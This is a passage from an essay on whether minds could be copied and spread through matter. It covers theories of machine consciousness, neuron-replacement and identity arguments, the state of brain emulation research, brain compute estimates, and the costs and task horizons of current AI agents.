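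On the other side, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a cautious form of substrate independence. A change of material is harmless only if the new system keeps the relevant structure, and if consciousness turns out to depend on precise continuous dynamics, a simulation has to track those too. But opponents of substrate independence must then name the causal role that the biological material plays. If some other material can play the same role, the difference in material is not decisive. This demand is reasonable, and the two best-known answers to it are quite different.

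### Wiring or metabolism

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies a conscious experience with the cause-and-effect structure of a physical system. Its measure, Φ, is roughly how much the system's parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Φ is zero in a network where signals only travel forwards, but it is above zero in a network with the right physical feedback loops, whatever the network is made of.

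The theory therefore implies that a conventional computer that perfectly simulated a brain would be hardly more conscious than one running a spreadsheet. On this view, consciousness depends on the wiring, not the program, and the wiring of a standard processor, which fetches instructions and data from a separate memory, lacks the necessary structure. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), a paper against substrate independence, cites the theory for this reason.

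The theory allows either computer to do useful work, and it doesn't favour living things. If it is true, the amount of experience in a saturated solar system depends on how engineers lay out their chips, and they might have no commercial reason to care. They could still make their chips more brain-like by accident, since communicating in spikes, as neurons do, can save energy.

The main trouble with the theory is that it seems impossible to test. Engineers could in principle "unfold" a network with feedback into a larger one that only runs forwards and gives the same response to every input. Under the theory, the original is conscious and the unfolded one is not, although both would give identical answers to any question an experimenter could ask.

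*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) applies a general form of this argument to functionalist theories too. Replacing a program with the shortest one that computes the same function leaves its behaviour unchanged. If a theory's verdict on whether the program is conscious changes, the theory conflicts with the behavioural evidence. If no such replacement could change the verdict, the theory adds nothing to that evidence. So a functionalist who rejects integrated information theory on these grounds faces the same problem.

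Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks consciousness may depend on life. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Seth starts from the theory that brains perceive by predicting their sensory signals and correcting the errors. Brains also predict signals from inside the body, such as heart rate, mainly to control the body's state, because a body that strays too far from its proper state dies. Seth connects moods and emotions with this kind of regulation. Staying alive also involves every cell, each of which constantly rebuilds its own parts. Computers don't rebuild themselves, so he suspects that they lack what experience depends on.

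Seth's latest statement of the view, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), emphasizes time more. An algorithm remains the same algorithm whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, but a brain that paused for long would decay. Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that his view is a minority one.

Commentators on the 2025 article mostly criticized the positive half of its case. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes biological naturalism but thinks that relying so heavily on prediction is probably a mistake. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can run on. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living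 systems, which may be the most awkward problem of all.

Premise 5 of the saturation argument requires an industry that produces its own mines, factories and robots. Seth says that a car factory doesn't produce itself, because it produces cars. The industry in premise 5 might not count as alive, and its individual computers would not renew themselves as cells do. But it would have more of the self-production Seth is looking for than any factory that exists today.

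Seth mostly does not pursue the capacity version. He says that intelligence is about doing things, so a good enough simulation of it may count as real intelligence. He does mention a more provocative possibility, that some biological forms of intelligence can never be simulated. Schwitzgebel separates the two ideas and asks what someone would have to show to establish each.

If living matter lets animals do something computers never will, that would damage both versions, but a biological naturalist would need to say what that is and why ordinary computers can't do it. If frogs are conscious, for instance, computers would have to be permanently unable to match a frog's behaviour and general mental organisation. Schwitzgebel thinks computers can't do this yet but are getting closer. If a computer could match the frog and still feel nothing, only the experience version would suffer. But consciousness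 would then seem to play no important role in the frog's psychology, which is a strange thing to believe.

Schwitzgebel also uses an argument he developed with Jeremy Pober. Sophisticated aliens have plausibly evolved in many materials, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if only creatures made like us were conscious. The argument works well against anyone who thinks carbon is special, but Seth already agrees that it isn't. The aliens would also presumably be alive, so they are weak evidence about whether computer chips could be conscious.

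If Seth is right, people could still manufacture conscious minds, but they would have to grow them or build machines that are alive in some relevant sense. They probably couldn't copy such a mind as a file, so matter would fill with experience more slowly, if at all.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that silicon can be conscious imagines a surgeon who gradually replaces someone's brain. In Moravec's version, from *Dualism Through Reductionism*, a robot surgeon models a clump of about 100 neurons in an awake patient and connects the model to the rest of the brain. The patient can press a button to switch between the clump and the model until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the clump and repeats the process until the skull is empty. Throughout, the patient's train of thought is never interrupted.

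Chalmers turns the story into an argument. Assume that each replacement part responds to its inputs exactly as the original did. The patient's behaviour then never changes, and if she said that she was conscious before the operation, she will say so afterwards. Her experience could do one of three things:

- **Vanish suddenly.** One neuron would then make the difference between full consciousness and none. If the surgeon replaced that neuron piece by piece, a single tiny piece might make the difference, which is hard to believe.
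- **Fade gradually.** Halfway through, she might see only in black and white while describing a red sunset and insisting that nothing had changed. She would be conscious and functioning normally but badly wrong about her own experience.
- **Stay as it was.** Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible.

This is called the "fading qualia" argument, "qualia" being philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience. Chalmers has a companion argument, "dancing qualia", that the experience would also keep the same character. If a silicon circuit made red things look blue, switching between it and the original neurons would make the patient's colours jump back and forth without her ever noticing.

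The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, swapping the material would change the patient's experience, and the set-up guarantees that she could not report the change. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person noticing.

Block is right that this is no proof. The argument depends on the premise that a rational person with a normally functioning brain can't be so wrong about what she is experiencing now, and someone who thinks that neurons are special can deny it. The question is also untestable in this set-up, because the patient would say the same things whether her experience stayed or faded. Her testimony, normally the best evidence available, can't settle it. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious.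 He is probably right, but his prediction is only about what people will believe.

Seth objects that the argument "fails at its first hurdle" because nobody could make a perfect silicon neuron. Some neurons apparently fire to clear metabolic waste, so an exact replacement would need a metabolism. Many neurons also use nitric oxide as a signal. It drifts freely through cell membranes, so a silicon brain would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

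With imperfect parts, Chalmers can no longer assume that the patient behaves exactly as before. But if patients with slightly imperfect silicon neurons kept complaining that colours were fading, that would be some evidence for Seth's view. Imperfect parts are a much smaller problem for the capacity version, which needs only a machine that does the job well enough.

The experience version remains unresolved. Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth and the Google DeepMind researcher Shane Legg, built a statistical model that combines how much weight someone gives to each kind of theory of consciousness with how that person reads the evidence about a particular system. A human scores 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00. Current large language models score anywhere from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this spread shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and is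 not an established range for the probability.

### Patterns, souls and survival

Moravec and Kurzweil hoped that people would be among the minds that spread through the solar system. But even a conscious upload might not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers points out that if he had a molecule-for-molecule twin, the two would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences. Killing Chalmers would still be a disaster for him, even if the twin lived. So preserving a person's organisation does not guarantee that the person survives.

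Chalmers makes the same point with a man called Dave, whose scan leaves him unharmed and produces a digital copy. Most people would say that the original, BioDave, still owns Dave's house, and the copy, DigiDave, does not. If DigiDave isn't Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain would turn him into Dave. Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

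Moravec rejects "body identity", the idea that a person is a particular piece of living matter. He defends "pattern identity", the idea that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". On this view, a person survives if a machine scans and dissolves their body, then rebuilds it elsewhere, because the pattern was never lost.

The physicist Mark Gubrud replied in a 2010 article that "pattern" is just a new name for the soul. Moravec and Kurzweil say they believe only in matter, yet they describe something that leaves one body, travels down a wire and arrives in another while remaining the true self. According to Gubrud, the only physical events are that a machine measures one object and changes another. He argues that anyone who avoided soul-like words would have to call the result a copy, and would notice that the original had been cut to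 pieces.

In *Why "Why Transhumanism Won't Work" Won't Work*, Torres (2010) accuses Gubrud of confusing whether an upload would have a mind with whether it would be the same person. Torres compares a mind to a letter H made of red dots. If blue dots replace the red ones in the same arrangement, the H is still there, and nothing ghostly has moved. In the comments, Gubrud asked who is supposed to be reading the H, but he also said he had never denied that working, conscious copies might be possible. Torres thinks his own upload would be conscious but would not be him. Although the exchange was bad-tempered, the two agree on everything the saturation argument requires.

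Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows how to discuss survival without appealing to souls. Parfit was a reductionist about persons, which is different from being a reductionist about the mind. He held that a person's existence over time consists entirely in more particular facts about a body, a brain, and a series of connected thoughts and memories. In his view, there is no further fact about whether the later person is "really" the earlier one. He compared this to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. People who knew this history could still argue about whether it is the same club, but there would be no further fact for them to discover.

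Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which includes memory, character and intentions. One person can be continuous in this way with several later people. Two replicas of Parfit couldn't both be him, since they would be two different people, but each could carry on his life equally well.

This answers Gubrud's question to Torres about which of *N* copies a person would continue as. No hidden fact picks one out. Gubrud is closer to Parfit than he sounds, since he told another reader that personal identity rests on the continuous life of one body and on no deeper fact.

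His charge does fit part of Moravec's essay. Moravec himself says that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications", because a pattern that can move between machines is in a way independent of all of them. He also wonders whether a person whose description merely existed, with nothing running it, would feel just as real, but he doesn't pursue the idea. If it were true, turning planets into computers would be pointless, because all the minds would exist anyway. Moravec's argument therefore requires the pattern to be run as a process, which takes matter and energy.

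These disputes about survival have little bearing on either version of saturation. A firm that runs a copy of a skilled engineer wants the skill, and loses nothing if the copy is legally and philosophically a new person. Fear of dying in the scanner might deter most volunteers, but one willing engineer could be copied any number of times.

### A million copies, or one mind a million times

Pattern identity has the odd consequence that a million fresh copies of someone would all be one person. Moravec thinks a person is like a sentence printed in thousands of books, which is still only one message. The copies gradually become different people once they start to have different experiences. If a machine makes two copies of a traveller and someone destroys one immediately, Moravec thinks nobody has died, but he calls it murder if both have lived for a year first. He doesn't claim to know when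 in that year destroying a copy becomes murder.

Part of the puzzle is only about words. A library with a thousand copies of *Hamlet* has one play and a thousand books. For the capacity version, we should count the books. A million copies of an accountant can do a million clients' accounts at once, and they begin to diverge as soon as they open different files. They also take far more hardware and electricity than one copy. So a million identical copies are a million minds in the capacity sense if they do separate work.

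A million copies of a mind that get the same question and run without randomness will all give the same answer and make the same mistake, so they don't provide a million independent opinions. If one mathematician is stuck on a proof, a million exact copies in the same state are stuck too, at least until they try different things.

Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. This seems right, because otherwise whether a computer added any experience to the world could depend on whether an identical computer was already running in another galaxy. The question seldom arises, since copies rarely stay identical for long, but it could arise for a mind that runs in step on three machines so that two can outvote a faulty one. The three machines do one worker's job, but if the mind is in pain, Bostrom's view implies that there are three pains.

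AI systems already in use raise a different counting problem, because many people can talk to the same model at once. Chandaria and colleagues describe recent work in which Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. It might be the model itself, a piece of hardware, the "thread" of a single conversation, or a "virtual instance" that can persist from one conversation to the next. Chalmers favours the virtual instance when a single model produces all the replies, and the thread when several models take turns. A popular model would then support many potential subjects, possibly one for every conversation in progress. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger fears that if systems like these could suffer, copying them and running them at high speed would multiply the suffering enormously.

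## Laboratory attempts to rebuild brains

Nobody has uploaded a person, a mouse or, despite some headlines in 2026, even a fly, so nobody has yet had to decide whether an uploaded person can suffer. According to the philosophical case for emulation, a good enough model of each small part of a brain should exist, but laboratories are finding such models hard to produce.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008. Emulating a brain requires preserving it, scanning it, tracing every cell through the images, giving each cell a rule for how it responds to its inputs, running the resulting model on a computer, and comparing it with the living animal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on each step since then and estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly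 on brain emulation.

Like the roadmap, they separate emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes and effects. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If a friend asked it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or say that it didn't.

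### From a dead brain to a wiring diagram

Technicians first flood the animal's brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place, which kills the animal. They then remove the brain, stain it and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope can show individual synapses in these sections, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. Fixed tissue lasts, so the scanning can take years. But researchers can't measure the cells' activity after death, so they have to record it beforehand in the same animal, which they rarely do.

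Software then follows each nerve fibre from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. A fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, so the software may join a branch to the wrong cell even if it rarely makes errors.

The first complete wiring diagram, or connectome, covered the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published it in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it done with coloured pens on printed photographs, and they had to combine pieces of several worms. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's errors took 33 person-years. A map of a male fly followed in September 2026. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, it has more than 166,000 neurons and includes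 the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord. Mapping the cord helps researchers who want a simulated brain to move a body.

For mammals, the best result is a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS consortium first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there in the living mouse, over 14 sessions, and then sliced and scanned the same tissue. Software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had checked about 1,700 of the outgoing fibres, so most of the map was still uncorrected software output. Surgeons removed a similar piece of human cortex, about a millionth of a brain, from an epilepsy patient, and the scans of it filled 1.4 petabytes. The first release of that data included 104 fully checked cells.

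| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, in several worms | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 with nerve cord | All | Those in the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | A millionth of the brain | Hundreds |

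Imaging a whole mouse brain would take twenty of the fastest electron microscopes about four years. A human brain would take around 30,000 microscopes a decade. The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, tracing all the neurons would cost $7 billion for a mouse and $8.6 trillion for a human. The mouse figure agrees with a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate, cited by Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Better software should cut the proofreading cost sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues think it has already reduced the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre to roughly that of imaging it.

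So tracing looks solvable with money and software. Since only one scan has to succeed, a price that would be absurd for a patient might be worth paying.

### What the diagram leaves out

A connectome is essentially a table of how many synapses run from each neuron to every other neuron. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists some of what it leaves out: how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers usually use the number of synapses as a stand-in for strength. The images from which a connectome is made may hold more information about strength than this count does, because bigger synapses were reliably stronger in experiments on mouse cortex.

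Chemical signalling is a harder problem. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can change the behaviour of cells they have no synapse with, for seconds to hours. In the worm alone, researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. One team used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but the signals often didn't go where it predicted, because some bypassed the synapses. None of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues review includes neuropeptides.

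Synapses can change within minutes as a brain learns, but a connectome is a snapshot and doesn't contain the rules for those changes. An emulation without those rules could at best have the original's old memories and would never form new ones, which would badly limit its use as a worker.

Some of the missing detail may not matter, since as many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two healthy worms of the same age. But nobody knows which details are safe to ignore.

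The obvious remedy is to fit the model to recordings of every neuron, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. In a mouse, scattered light hides everything deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that full recordings of a human brain will never be possible. They plan to learn from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, and then apply those rules to scans of larger brains. This is sensible, but it depends on the rules holding in those brains too. Mineault points out that wiring drives much of what a fly's brain does, while a mammal's cortex depends much more on learning.

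### Worms and flies on a computer

The most complete worm model is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles and the surrounding fluid. Its builders adjusted the synapses until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model wriggles towards a chemical attractant in a realistic zigzag, but so far it does little else.

The best evidence for premise 2 from brain research is probably the fly model published in 2024 by Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and colleagues. In this extremely simple model, each of some 127,000 neurons adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, fires when it reaches a threshold and then resets. All the neurons have the same electrical properties. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant for the whole brain. The team set that constant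 so that strongly stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

After fitting only that one number, the team made 164 predictions about feeding and grooming and checked them against experiments, many of which switched particular neurons on or off in living flies. The model got 91% right, which suggests that the wiring contains much of what matters for these two behaviours. But both are close to reflexes, and automated video analysis has identified more than 100 distinct states of behaviour in flies, not including most social behaviour. The model's neurons are also silent until stimulated, unlike those in a living brain.

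In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected this kind of model to a virtual fly body and released a video of the virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. According to Carboncopies, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly, and millions of people saw the posts. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

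The brain model controlled the body through only a few types of neuron. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes two types for steering, one for forward speed and one for extending the feeding tube. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could control a body when the model seemed to have no nerve cord. Apparently the brain model supplied commands such as "turn" and "go faster", and other software converted them into movements of the six legs.

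About two weeks later, The Transmitter reports, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington attached a simulation of a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained it until it could control the body. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an ordinary neural network, which learned from recordings of real flies' movements. If a virtual fly can walk with a worm's wiring or no animal's wiring, realistic walking is very weak evidence that anyone has reproduced a fly's brain. The video of a fly playing the game Beat Saber that spread in September 2026 is also very weak evidence. Its maker said that the model was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others.

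Better tests would look for things nobody tuned the model to do. A real fly has a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves round the ring as the fly turns. A good emulation should have this too, and should go wrong in the same way as a real fly when experimenters disable the same cells.

Predicting the activity of individual neurons is another demanding test. One group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 time steps ahead, each lasting about 0.7 seconds. Extrapolating from their scaling trend, predicting 180 steps would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A model can't be expected to predict activity perfectly, because small errors grow and two runs of the same real brain would also differ. The 2008 roadmap proposed accepting any error smaller than the brain's own variation from one trial to the next.

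Researchers have also begun to simulate the fly's brain and nerve cord together, which reduces the need for invented controllers. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses no training. *The cyborg fly* (2026) finds that reflexes survive when engineered parts move the body, but that coordination still needs stand-ins. These results are real progress and fairly represent how far the whole field has got.

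Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. This seems very unlikely because nobody has traced even 1% of a mouse brain. The Allen Institute estimates that emulating a human brain is a few decades away.

Suppose all these projects fail. Neuropeptides might prove impossible to measure on a large scale, or a mouse simulated from a brain scan might only twitch. Such failures would cast doubt on the demanding form of premise 2, but not on the easier form. They would show that brains rely on something the modellers left out, but not that every machine able to do a person's work must rely on it too. Developers already train capable systems without copying anybody's brain.

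### How much computing a brain takes

The effort to rebuild brains has also produced estimates of how much computing power would match one. The best-known early figure comes from Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, who started from the retina because scientists understood it well and robot builders had written programs that did a similar job:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
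2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10^9 instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10^14.

The third step, scaling by volume, is shaky. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would have given 10^12. Moravec did have a rough check on his estimate. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power Moravec estimated for a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about the same fraction of his brainpower to chess.

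Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, counts signals instead. A brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software. That figure serves here as one brain-equivalent, with an uncertainty of about four orders of magnitude.

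Moravec and Carlsmith both estimated the computing power needed to do what a brain does. Moravec said that his figure, which allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, was probably too low to simulate actual neurons. Emulation could require far more computing power, depending on how much biological detail it needs. The 2008 roadmap gave estimates for a human brain from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. At the top of that range, a single mind would need ten billion times the theoretical speed of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips that the company xAI built, and premise 3 would be false for emulations.

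The 2025 report uses simpler models and gets much lower numbers. It estimates that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second. Multiplying by the number of human neurons gives roughly 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17, which is 30 to 300 times Carlsmith's central figure. These models leave out neuropeptides and long-term learning, so an emulation would probably need more computation than this.

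One of the chips in Colossus can do about 10^15 operations per second, so by Carlsmith's estimate a single chip already has the raw speed of a brain. But an emulation also has to store the state of every synapse and pass signals between chips, and chips' capacity to do this has improved much more slowly than their raw speed. Lu and colleagues used 14,012 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion very simple neurons, with connections estimated from brain scans. Their model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, so simulating one day of brain activity would take at least two months.

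## What deployed AI systems show about copying

No computer can yet run a simulated human brain at full speed, but AI companies already run vast numbers of copies of their models. These models can do only part of what a person can, so they are at best partial minds in the capacity sense. They are still the best evidence on premise 3, because customers buy their work every day at public prices.

### Why the second copy is cheap

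A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model predicts the next token (a piece of text, about three-quarters of a word) trillions of times, and a program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Further training rewards the model for solving problems. The finished weights are stored in a file, and any suitable computer that loads the file can do what the original model does.

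Leading companies keep most details of this process secret, but Meta published them for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024 with 405 billion weights. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running the finished model takes about two. Meta used about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

- Training took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or about 3.8 × 10^25.
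- Running the model takes 2 × 405 billion operations per token, or about 8 × 10^11.

A current server with eight AI chips does about 30 × 10^15 operations per second, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Training Llama on one such server at full speed would take about 40 years. After training, the arithmetic for each new token would take less than a thirty-thousandth of a second.

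Meta used about 31 million chip-hours on training, which would cost about $60 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Newer models cost more. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. But a developer pays for training only once, so a billion dollars spread over a hundred million copies comes to $10 per copy.

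Copies can also share a server. To produce a token, the chips have to read all the weights from memory, which is slow compared with the arithmetic. Suppose the server reads 60 trillion bytes a second and each weight takes one byte. It can then read all of Llama's weights about 150 times a second, so a single conversation would get about 150 tokens a second, although the chips could do the arithmetic for 37,000. The software therefore handles many conversations together, reading each weight once and using it for all of them. In this example, about 250 conversations would use the chips' full arithmetic capacity.

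Each conversation also needs its own memory, called a cache, to store the results of processing the text so far. Long conversations need a lot of it, so a server may run out of memory before it runs out of computing power. Running more copies then requires more servers, with the chips and electricity to run them.

### What the work costs

One recent experiment allows a fairly direct comparison with the time humans take. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists. The agents were models that could use tools such as web search and run code. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem was to adapt a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. This took an author of the original paper about a day, and the researchers estimate that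 other qualified experts would have needed several days.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five, got 49 of the 50 final answers right when it had web access. It seemed at first to have missed several more, but those mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The run cost $116.28, or $2.33 a problem. If a physicist costs $400 a day and needs a full day for a problem, the physicist costs about 170 times as much as the model.

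The run used 37 million tokens, at an average of about $3 per million. Nearly 34 million of these were text the model had already processed and could fetch from its cache, and providers charge less for cached text. Astra wrote fewer than a million tokens.

Two of the other agents used "open-weight" models, whose developers let anyone download the file, so people outside the company can copy them without paying for training. One of these models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 27 of the problems for $37.42, which is cheaper per correct answer than Astra. But a buyer who didn't already know the answers would have had to find out which 23 were wrong.

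The price also leaves out the work of deciding what to calculate, because the physicists supplied precise questions with checkable answers. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor judges of which problems are worth working on, and are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the first is too hard. So $2.33 covers one stage of a physicist's work, and an hour of an expert's time to check the answer would cost far more.

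Agents that work all day are less of a bargain. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay. A Russian news report on the same figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the agents' working time at 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about $420 for an agent's eight-hour day, or $53 an hour, which is roughly what a skilled professional costs, though the two averages may not be strictly comparable. An agent may do much more in an hour than a person, and running it presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price, but the cost of the physics result clearly can't be generalized to all mental work.

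The researchers seem to think the agents are worth running. More than two thirds ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. More recently, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after less than three months. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The price per token fell by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer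 tokens or cheaper kinds of token. OpenAI reported these results itself and presumably chose flattering comparisons, but even a much slower decline would soon make any particular skill cheap. Binder argues in AI Frontiers that if the first AI able to do all human cognitive work cost as much as a person, it would cost a fraction of that within a year.

### How much of a person's job they can do

Cheap copies matter for the saturation argument only if they can replace people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress towards this with a "time horizon". It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long skilled people take to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. A model with a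 ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much sooner than a person would.

The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026), and had reached about an hour by March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

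The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even though it may come from a few people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But an error as large as the typical difference between one person's speed and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

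Equal multiples of human time don't add equal difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Recent models have progressed in the harder range, above 30 minutes.

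Results are less impressive on ordinary work. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the estimate is 35%. These figures suggest a 50% time horizon, as METR defines it, of roughly two or three hours inside the company, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses a stricter standard of 80% success. By this standard, the horizon is about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, even after Naam raises the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Projections based on general capability scores give horizons 33 to 41 times as long.

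Calling the charts wrong seems too strong, since METR's benchmark differs from a company's daily work. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and someone who knows the code well may be up to ten times faster. That could explain most of the gap at 50% success. But Naam is right that reliability matters a great deal to an employer. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a ten-step job without a mistake only about 11% of the time.

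The agents' abilities are also uneven. They succeeded at 79% of OpenAI's tasks on monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those on writing code for the systems that serve models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

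METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can reward a model more easily for working code or a correct sum than for good judgement.

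Even within physics, the results depend on the test. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions of published theoretical results and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without outside materials, the models solved between 19% and 74% of the problems. This test grades the reasoning steps, while TheoPhysEval grades only the final answer. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a deliberately difficult benchmark across fields such as chip design, finance and law, on which the best model scores 12%.

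Binder expects enormous growth once machines can do everything, but he wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to that point and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. So far, premise 3 holds for particular skills. Nobody has a complete AI worker yet, so we can't observe what copying one would cost.

### Brain-equivalents in a data centre

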